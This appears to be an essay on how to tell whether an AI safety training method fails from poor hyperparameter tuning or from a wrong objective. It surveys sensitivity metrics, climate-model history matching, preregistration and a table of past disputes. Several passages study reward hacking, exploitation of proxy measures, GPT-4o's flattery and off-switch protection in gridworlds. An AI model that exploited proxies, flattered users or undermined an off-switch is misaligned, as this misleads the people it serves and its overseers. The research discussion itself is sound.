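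*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gives an example of a sweep with too few seeds. Its method trains agents on comparisons between outcomes instead of numerical rewards. A sweep with three seeds suggested that this method was less sensitive to its settings than competing methods. The researchers then fixed a test design before running ten seeds. On one task, the worst setting of their method kept 89% of the best setting's gain, against 54% for PPO. On the other task, it kept only 74%, against 92% for PPO, so they withdrew the claim.

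### Whether one setting works everywhere

A developer who finds a good λ for one model will want to know whether it will suit the next. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's sensitivity as the performance it loses when one setting h has to serve for every environment e:

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h\,\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

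Γ is the score in an environment, rescaled so that the 5th percentile of all results in that environment is 0 and the 95th is 1. Suppose one setting scores 1.0 and 0.2 in two environments, another scores 0.3 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.7 in both. Tuning separately for each environment gives an average of 0.95, and the best single setting gives 0.7. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.25.

One study tested PPO with several kinds of normalisation, using 625 hyperparameter settings, five simulated robots and 200 seeds, for over 4.3 million runs in total. No version both raised performance and lowered sensitivity to hyperparameters. Advantage normalisation, which had helped Xu and colleagues improve PPO, raised both performance and sensitivity. In two of its three forms, sensitivity rose more than performance did. Some of the improvement that researchers credit to such changes may therefore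 come from tuning hyperparameters for each task.

Another measure is how many settings a researcher must tune separately for each environment to reach 95% of the best performance. Two algorithms can be equally sensitive, yet one may need careful tuning of only one setting and the other of four.

Adkins and colleagues warn that the results depend on which environments are chosen and how fine the grid is, and that adding easy environments could make an algorithm look less sensitive. The measure is also limited for judging safety methods, because it shows whether good settings carry over between environments but not how wide the range of working settings is. Both terms in the formula use only the best settings, so an algorithm that works at only one value of λ has a sensitivity of zero if that value is the same in every environment. An algorithm that fails equally at every setting also has a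 sensitivity of zero.

Later work therefore also reports peak performance. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) found that one version of soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm, had a clearly higher peak than the original and about the same sensitivity. Kasimbeg and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference. In their table, a score of 1 roughly means that a setting reaches the target performance just as time runs out, on average across nine tasks. A setting fails if it scores 0.2 or less.

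| Optimiser | Tuned for each task | Best single setting | Share kept | Settings that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 65.5% | 70% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61.4% | 1% |
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47.0% | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 41.5% | 85% |

Muon is the fastest optimizer with per-task tuning, while NAdamW is the fastest without it. If someone tried five random settings of AdEMAMix, all five would fail about 44% of the time.

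### Two sweeps from safety papers

Nguyen and colleagues got their best result with a safety penalty of C = 30. They tried 20, 30 and 40 but nothing in between, so the range of good values could be nearly 20 wide or much narrower. They ran the sweep on a model with half a billion parameters, and didn't repeat it on the larger model they also trained.

They also varied one setting at a time. Their second setting, here called a, gives extra weight to comparisons in which the preferred answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. They tried eight values of C with a fixed at 0.2, then six values of a with C fixed at 30, which covers 13 of the 48 combinations. By their formula, the weight on such a comparison at the start of training is roughly proportional to

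$$e^{\,C(1+a)}$$

so the two settings may partly be doing the same job.

| C | a | C(1 + a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2 | 36 | best |
| 30 | 0.5 | 45 | somewhat worse |
| 30 | 0.6 | 48 | sharp drop |
| 40 | 0.2 | 48 | drop |

Both sweeps went wrong when C(1 + a) reached 48. If C(1 + a) is what matters, C = 40 with a = 0 might have worked well, and the peak at 30 is partly due to the value a happened to have. The match may be a coincidence, but training at a few of the untested combinations would settle it. Nguyen and colleagues do show that at least one good combination exists for that model.

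*TherapyGym* swept the penalty λ over 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, but gives scores only for the first two. Its evaluations used 20 conversations with four kinds of violation, so the fall in the violation rate from 0.43 to 0.13 probably means that violations fell from about 34 to 10. That drop is too large to be explained by the choice of conversations. The sweep therefore supports the claim that a penalty of 0.1 works better than none, but it doesn't show where the working range ends.

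The larger penalties often made the total reward negative, but a negative total can't have destabilised training by itself. Training compares each conversation's reward with others in the same group, so subtracting a constant from all of them wouldn't change the comparison. A large penalty could still outweigh the differences in skill.

The scale of λ is uncertain too. The paper's formula adds up nine skill scores. The untrained model's scores total 1.42 on average, and it commits 1.5 violations per conversation, so with λ = 0.2 its average reward should be 1.12. If the code averages the nine scores instead, the reward would be −0.14, which fits the paper's description better. In that case, λ = 0.1 is nine times as strict, relative to the skill scores, as it would be under the formula.

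### How climate scientists tell the two errors apart

Climate models contain adjustable numbers for processes too small or complex to compute directly, such as the size at which ice in a cloud turns to snow. When a model gets the climate wrong, these numbers may be badly chosen, or the model may lack something that no choice of numbers can supply. A slide heading in *Discrepancy Quantification* (Williamson, 2013) reads "Tuning error or structural error?"

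One way to answer it is *history matching*, which began in the oil industry. Instead of looking for the best setting, scientists rule out settings that are clearly bad. For each setting x, they calculate an *implausibility*:

$$I(x)=\frac{\big|\,z-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\,\big|}{\sqrt{V_{\text{obs}}+V_{\text{model}}+V_{\text{em}}}}$$

Here z is the observation and f(x) is the climate model's output. A full run takes a lot of computing time, so scientists predict f(x) for most settings with an *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation that they fit to a limited number of real runs. The three variances allow for errors in the observation, imperfections in the climate model and uncertainty in the emulator. Scientists commonly reject any setting with an implausibility above 3.

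The search proceeds in waves. After each wave of rejections, scientists run the climate model at some of the surviving settings, fit a better emulator and reject more settings. In one application Williamson describes, four observations of temperature and rainfall ruled out about 56% of the settings of HadCM3, a British climate model.

As *Semi-automatic tuning of coupled climate models with multiple intrinsic timescales* (2022) notes, history matching can rule out every setting. In principle, the model's structure is then at fault. But a setting that survives isn't necessarily good. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (2026), which applies the method to particle physics, points out that implausibility can be low just because the uncertainties are large.

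In *Identifying and removing structural biases in climate models with history matching*, Williamson, Blaker and colleagues (2014) applied history matching to the current that circles Antarctica, which was too strong in the climate model HadCM3. They counted a bias as structural if changing the parameters couldn't remove it without causing more serious biases. Changing the parameters made the current more realistic and also improved other features, including rainfall and the saltiness of the sea surface, so its excess strength looked like a tuning error.

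Only about 1% of the original parameter space was predicted to be free of structural bias in both the current and sea surface temperatures. Finding those settings meant tuning several ocean and atmosphere parameters together. A modeller who adjusted one parameter at a time, or tried 60 random settings, could easily have concluded that the model was broken.

### When nothing survives

An empty result can have other causes, such as sparse sampling. Yang and colleagues check for this by drawing far more candidate settings before they conclude that the model is at fault. This takes little compute because the emulator evaluates the settings. They also describe trade-offs in which the model can match each observation separately but not all of them at once. A safety method has the same problem if some coefficients make it safe and others make it useful, but no coefficient does both.

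The allowance for model error can hide a structural fault. Suppose the observation is 10, the predicted output is 14 and the three variances add up to 1. The implausibility is 4, so the setting is ruled out. Raising the allowance until the variances add up to 4 lowers the implausibility to 2, and the setting is kept. In controlled experiments, Yang and colleagues found that tolerating structural error in this way biased the parameters towards values that compensated for the error. They prefer to drop the observations that the model can't match and tune on the rest.

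A safety team can't do that if safety is the target the model fails to match. Trained models also differ from climate models because a climate model computes its output from its parameters, whereas a coefficient affects a trained model only through an optimiser. If a sweep rules out every coefficient, the cause may be the optimiser rather than the objective.

Climate scientists also have observations that don't depend on their model, while a developer may have no measurement of the intended goal. Training rewards an AI model for exploiting whatever measurement there is, and nothing in a climate model's equations creates that pressure. Finally, emulators usually assume that similar settings give similar results, and the sudden failures that Pan and colleagues found violate that assumption.

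The basic test still carries over with a small change. A climate model can miss an observation in either direction, but a safety limit matters in only one. If the limit L is a 5% violation rate, a researcher can average the measured rate h over several seeds and calculate

$$J(\lambda)=\frac{h(\lambda)-L}{\text{standard error of } h(\lambda)}$$

If the standard error is 1 point, a coefficient that gives a 9% violation rate has J = 4, and the researcher can rule it out. A coefficient that gives 7% has J = 2, so the researcher keeps it until they have run more seeds. They can rule out coefficients that make the model useless with the same calculation, with the sign reversed.

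### Reading the curve

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that an algorithm is insensitive to a setting if its performance curve is nearly flat over a wide range of values. If the results are both safe and useful across that range, the objective's defenders have settings that work, and anyone can find them. But the curve can also be flat because the safety test misses the harm at every value, or because the runs were too short for the weaker penalties to fail.

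If performance changes greatly within a small range of values, the algorithm is sensitive and choosing a value will be difficult. A narrow peak may still contain a good setting, but a single high point may also be the luckiest of many runs. Repeating the peak and its neighbours with new seeds will usually show which it is. If the best value is the largest or smallest tested, the true peak may lie outside the sweep.

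Whether a curve has a plateau or a peak can depend on the standard used to judge it. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested five values of a coefficient λ in a method for combining several rewards.

| λ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 55.4% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 60.7% | 57.0% |

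The paper concludes that the method doesn't need narrow tuning, since all five values beat the two alternatives, which scored 37.5% and 51.2%. The results form a plateau if the standard is beating those alternatives, but only one value passes if the standard is 60%.

A flat line at a bad level may not count against the objective, because the setting may have had little influence on training. In the flat penalty sweep by Liu and colleagues, for example, the code turned points into ranks, which may have limited the penalty's influence. AdEMAMix, one of the optimisers that Kasimbeg and colleagues tested, provides a clearer example. Its distinctive feature, a long memory of past gradients, phases in gradually. One entry accidentally set the phase-in to 500,000 steps, while the training runs lasted at most about 113,000. The feature therefore had little effect, and the entry came second as a well-tuned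 version of AdamW, an older optimiser. A sweep over the length of that memory would have been nearly flat.

Researchers can test for this by including a penalty so large that the agent ought to do nothing. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, either the penalty isn't being used in training or the harmful behaviour doesn't incur it. Logging the penalty during training will show which.

The jump from harmful to inert, as in SafeLife, has at least three explanations. The sweep may have skipped a narrow working range, which testing more values around the jump will reveal. If it doesn't, the researcher can replace the penalty with a limit on the same measured harm. If the limit works, the problem was the weighted sum. If the limit fails too, the harm measure may be faulty, and comparing its values for a careful solution and a destructive one will help to show this.

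## What each side should have to show

Even a careful sweep won't settle a dispute if each side can decide afterwards what the results mean. A defender can answer a bad result by proposing another setting, and a critic can answer a good one by raising the standard. The rules below are proposed to prevent both. They draw on the disputes above and on practices from other sciences, but no research community has adopted them as a set.

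### Severe tests

The proposal starts from Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the hypothesis must have been very likely to do worse in the test if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is severe.

Suppose a safety method is useless, but each of its settings has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If a developer tries 20 settings, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a pass by the best of 20 is poor evidence that the method works. If the developer then reruns the winning setting with new seeds, a useless method has only a 5% chance of passing again, so a second pass is much better evidence.

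Mayo also warns against treating the refutation of one rival as support for a hypothesis when other rivals remain. A white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it is hardly evidence that 90% of swans are white. The same mistake is easy to make in disputes about safety methods. Besides bad tuning or a wrong objective, a failure may be due to coding errors, faulty safety tests or an optimiser that fails at every setting, so evidence against one explanation is not automatically evidence for another. It is better to argue about whether at least one coefficient in a stated range meets a stated standard, because the only alternative is that none does.

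### What both sides settle before any run

Before any training, the defender and the critic should agree in writing on four things:

1. the intended goal or the best available measure of it, plus a separate final test that nobody uses for tuning;
2. how safe and how useful a model has to be, in numbers;
3. the family of objectives, the range of each coefficient and how they will search it;
4. a tuning budget that is equal for every method they compare.

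The dispute over Adam and SGD shows why the range of values tested matters. Cooper and colleagues found that tuning Adam's ε removed its disadvantage against SGD. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, repeated the comparison across many values of ε and the learning rate. They found that the learning rate almost entirely determined which optimiser won and that ε hardly mattered. But their largest ε was 0.0001, while Cooper's group ended up with values above ten billion. Bell and colleagues also compared the optimisers at the same learning rate instead of tuning it separately for each. Both findings may be right, because the two groups answered different questions.

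The safety test needs as much care as the training. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented the finding as robust. Vaccaro's template for such experiments has researchers record the exact model versions, the full prompts, the instructions to any AI judge, the rule for handling refusals, and what they tried beforehand.

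The measure of the goal can also be wrong. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict as a hypothesis, and designs a test that the algorithm would probably fail if the claim were false. Defenders and critics could test the measure in the same way by adding known bad cases, such as flattering answers or damage outside a sensor's view, and checking that it gives them lower scores.

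### The defender's burden

A defender who says a method works should produce a setting, or a rule for choosing one, without using the final test. Laidlaw and colleagues would not have met this requirement, because they chose their penalty strengths by the true reward.

The chosen setting should then meet the agreed standard with new seeds, in environments not used for tuning, and under stronger optimisation, such as longer training or a larger model. Ten successful seeds don't rule out a high failure rate, because a setting that fails 26% of the time would still pass all ten about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 seeds without a failure.

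The defender should be free to change the coefficient for a longer run or a larger model if the rule predicted the change. A value found only after the old one has failed is a new claim and needs a new test.

Good methods could also fail these requirements. A method with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests will pass all four only 66% of the time. Each test therefore needs enough data that a method that meets the standard by a comfortable margin will rarely fail.

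### The critic's burden

Someone defending an objective needs to show only one setting that works, but a critic has to rule out every setting. Bell and colleagues describe earlier rebuttals in the Adam dispute as "proof by existence" and object that a single favourable point is weak evidence of how two methods compare in general. Their objection is a good reason to require that the defender's setting also work outside the conditions in which it was found, but the critic still has to cover the whole range.

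A critic could show that the objective is wrong with a proof like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's for the recommender system, if the actual method satisfies the proof's assumptions. Or the critic could show that a bad solution scores better on the written objective than a good one at every coefficient in the range. The defender should choose the good solution, since otherwise the critic could win by picking a weak one.

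If the critic can do neither, they could search thoroughly enough to put an upper limit on the range of settings that work. The same search should first succeed on a similar problem where a working setting is already known. Otherwise, its failure on the original problem would be weak evidence that the range is narrow.

When neither side meets its burden, the dispute is unresolved, and both sides should be willing to write that down.

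### Changing the measurement, then the formula

Two experiments, each with a full sweep, would separate many of the faults. In the first, researchers keep the formula, model, optimiser, data and budget, but replace the proxy or harm meter with the best available measure of the goal. In the second, they keep the measurements and tuning budget but change the formula, for example by limiting harm instead of penalising it.

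The table shows what would happen in the earlier examples with three actions. "Works" means that the sweep finds a setting that meets the standard.

| Fault | Original method | Better measurement | New formula | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few values of λ tried before | works | works | works | works |
| Faulty meter | fails | works | fails | works |
| Weighted sum skips the good compromise | fails | fails | works | works |
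| Faulty meter and skipped compromise | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Broken optimiser | fails | fails | fails | fails |

As in those examples, a limit can't correct a faulty meter, and a better meter can't recover a compromise that a weighted sum skips.

If a better measure fixes the behaviour, the old proxy is the most likely cause of the problem, because the same optimiser and formula can evidently produce good behaviour. But the new measure may have helped because it is easier to optimise or has a different scale. If its values are eight times higher, λ = 3 has the same effect as λ = 24 did with the old proxy, so the original sweep may have stopped too low. The model may also learn to exploit the new measure, so the researchers should judge its behaviour with the final test they kept back.

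If a new formula succeeds where the old one failed on an equal budget, developers have a good reason to switch. But the old formula could still work within a narrow range of settings that the sweep missed. An equal number of runs can also favour the formula with fewer settings to tune.

If nothing works even with both changes, the remaining possible causes are the optimiser, the code, the model's capacity, a standard that no model can meet, and a "best measure" that isn't good enough. Scoring a known good solution on the new objective would show whether training had missed a better solution.

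Laidlaw and colleagues came close to running both experiments in their insulin simulation. Training on the true reward produced good policies, so the optimiser could find them. Changing the penalty also produced good policies, which shows that a suitable penalty could contain the proxy's fault.

### Whether plans made in advance help

Researchers who *preregister* a study publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals now offer this format.

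The evidence for ordinary preregistration is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples. If preregistration had stopped researchers from picking favourable analyses, one would also expect fewer positive results and smaller effects, but the study found neither. In parapsychology, by contrast, *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) found significant results in 16% of preregistered studies and 46.6% of others.

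Registered reports look stronger than ordinary papers. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes another in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as much more rigorous and no less novel. These differences may come partly from the kinds of researchers and questions each format attracts.

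Preregistration is also of limited use if researchers can abandon the plan. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that it doesn't make a test's severity easier to judge when researchers are allowed to deviate. The paper also recounts the objection that testing a large theory piece by piece, as Mayo does, could make the whole theory look less probable as successful tests are added, because several claims are never more likely to be true together than any one of them alone. Mayo's account can answer this because severity measures how well researchers have probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

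Machine learning researchers have tried these ideas on a small scale. In 2020, the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a workshop on pre-registration, where reviewers judged proposals by their arguments and experimental design instead of their results. The proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (PMLR, 2020), contain 23 papers, which shows some interest but not that the format made the findings more reliable.

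Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a two-stage preregistration plan. Before training, researchers record the problem, the data, the measures of success and the methods they will compare. After tuning, but before the final test, they record the chosen settings and whether they have already seen the test data. The second stage would be a natural time for a defender to name a coefficient.

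Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the plan, then asked what they would do if the test result were disappointing. Three said they would keep to the plan, but the other three described going back to the test data in ways that could have made their results misleading. Six students are too few to estimate how common this is, but their answers suggest that someone other than the defender or the critic should hold the final test.

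### Running every reasonable version

A *multiverse analysis* repeats a study under many reasonable combinations of choices, and a *specification curve* plots the results in order. A sweep over coefficients does part of this, but a full multiverse analysis would also vary the seeds, prompts, judges and training length.

The method can expose fragile results. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that only a few versions of an earlier study gave a similar outcome to the original. None of the versions that divided time into periods of 7 or 15 days reached the same conclusions.

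In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to do this for ten published studies. One agent listed the possible choices, another removed invalid ones before anyone had seen an estimate, and others ran and checked the analyses. In two of the studies, the main finding was not statistically significant in any valid version. In five, the published paper included a claim of robustness that its own data did not support.

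But AI agents also make it easier to search for a preferred answer. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposing conclusions from the same data, even after the researchers scrambled the link between immigration and attitudes. The gap between their conclusions was similar when the researchers fixed in advance what the agents should estimate.

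An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and most of the human reviewers approved 31 of the 40 reports they saw. So a defender and a critic could each produce a respectable analysis of the same sweep, and peer review might not reveal how either had chosen their analysis. Miao and colleagues propose publishing an *m-value*, the probability that another way of analysing the data would support a claim at least as extreme as the one reported. For a sweep, the simplest safeguard is to publish every run, including the failures.

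### Working with an opponent

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design and run a study together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 participants in 13 such projects. About a third reported that beliefs had changed, a quarter reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, and 27 would do it again.

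Everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, so the survey probably missed the worst experiences. Still, the results suggest that these collaborations are better at producing good experiments than at persuading anyone to concede. The lack of concessions matters less when both sides have already written down what would count as success.

Participants recommended a neutral arbiter and a written agreement that works "almost as a contract". One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which. An arbiter in a tuning dispute could similarly hold the final test and hide from the judges which method and coefficient produced each model.

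### Cost, scale and catastrophe

Sixty full-size training runs of a frontier model may be too expensive for anyone. Even 60 small runs, each using 1% of the computing power of a full run, would together use 60% of it. So the proofs and score comparisons that need no new training should come first. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that registered reports give researchers early feedback, which is more valuable when experiments need a lot of computing power.

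AI agents can help with planning and analysis, but they don't make the training runs cheaper. Gao and Xiao spent only tens of dollars per paper, though they were analysing existing data. If a test costs too much to run, the claim is still untested, and the cost is not evidence for either side.

Results from small experiments may also not hold for large models. Pan and colleagues found proxies that seemed safe until agents passed a certain size. To address this, researchers can run the sweep at several sizes, publish a prediction for the next size up and check it with one larger run. Similarly, Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose a formula using small samples, and it correctly predicted the results of much larger ones. A successful prediction justifies some extrapolation but can't rule out a sudden change at larger sizes, so a verdict should include the sizes at which researchers tested the method.

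The most serious objection is that when a single failure could be catastrophic, the burden of proof should fall entirely on the defender. This is right for decisions about deployment. If a failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as a success does good, deployment is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below about 0.1%. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 3,000 representative trials without a failure, so ten good seeds are far too few. An unresolved dispute is then reason enough not to deploy, even if the critic has proved nothing.

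But declining to deploy a method doesn't show that its objective is wrong. A critic who wants researchers to stop working on the method should still have to meet the critic's burden. The defender's burden should also apply to whatever replaces the method. Otherwise, a team could drop an unproven safety penalty and deploy the model with no protection.

### The disputes under these standards

The table applies the standards to the main disputes described so far. The researchers weren't trying to meet these standards, so a gap in the third column isn't necessarily a flaw in their work. "Wrong objective" applies only to the family and standard they studied.

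| Dispute | Shown | Missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLife side-effect penalty | Harm at low λ, inaction at high λ | Finer sweep near the jump; a limit in place of the penalty | Unresolved |
| Classifier with a 70% target | 20 fixed coefficients missed the target | Values between 1 and 2.15 | Probably a tuning failure |
| Adam against SGD | Tuning ε removed Adam's disadvantage | An agreed range for ε | Adam's loss was a tuning failure; the value of adaptive steps is unresolved |
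| Refusals lost in fine-tuning | Gentler training prevented most unsafe answers to plain requests | More seeds; a setting that resists jailbreaks | Largely a tuning failure for plain requests; unresolved for jailbreaks |
| Recommender that ignores well-being | Proof for every positive weighting | Evidence that real systems fit the assumptions | Wrong objective under those assumptions |
| Penalties for using loopholes | Recall stayed largely flat up to λ = 20 | Training on the points instead of ranks | Unresolved |
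| GPT-4o's flattery | The combined update increased it | Sweep over the weight on thumbs ratings | Unresolved |
| KL penalty on actions, insulin | 14 coefficients failed; a rival penalty succeeded with fewer tries | Proof for this simulation; longer runs | Strong case for a wrong objective |
| PPO on programming problems | Better settings turned a large loss into a gain | Scores on the written objective | Tuning failure |
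| DPO with unrated answers | A bad policy ties with the ideal one at every β | The DPO loss of the large model that failed | Changing β can't exclude the bad policy, but better data can |
| DPO with a limited model | A bad policy outscores a good one at every β | How often real comparisons are so unbalanced | Wrong objective for that mix of comparisons |
| DPO in long training | It deteriorated more than χPO at β = 0.05 | Any β above 0.05 | Unresolved |
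| CCS probes for truth | Proof that arbitrary properties score as well as truth | A way to predict which property training finds | The objective can't single out truth |
| Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders | The absorbing dictionary scores better at every positive λ | The same comparison on real activations | Wrong objective in the worked example, and probably more widely |
| Simple AUP and the off-switch | No λ both finished the crate task and protected the switch | Tests outside small gridworlds | Wrong objective, which a longer comparison with inaction fixed |
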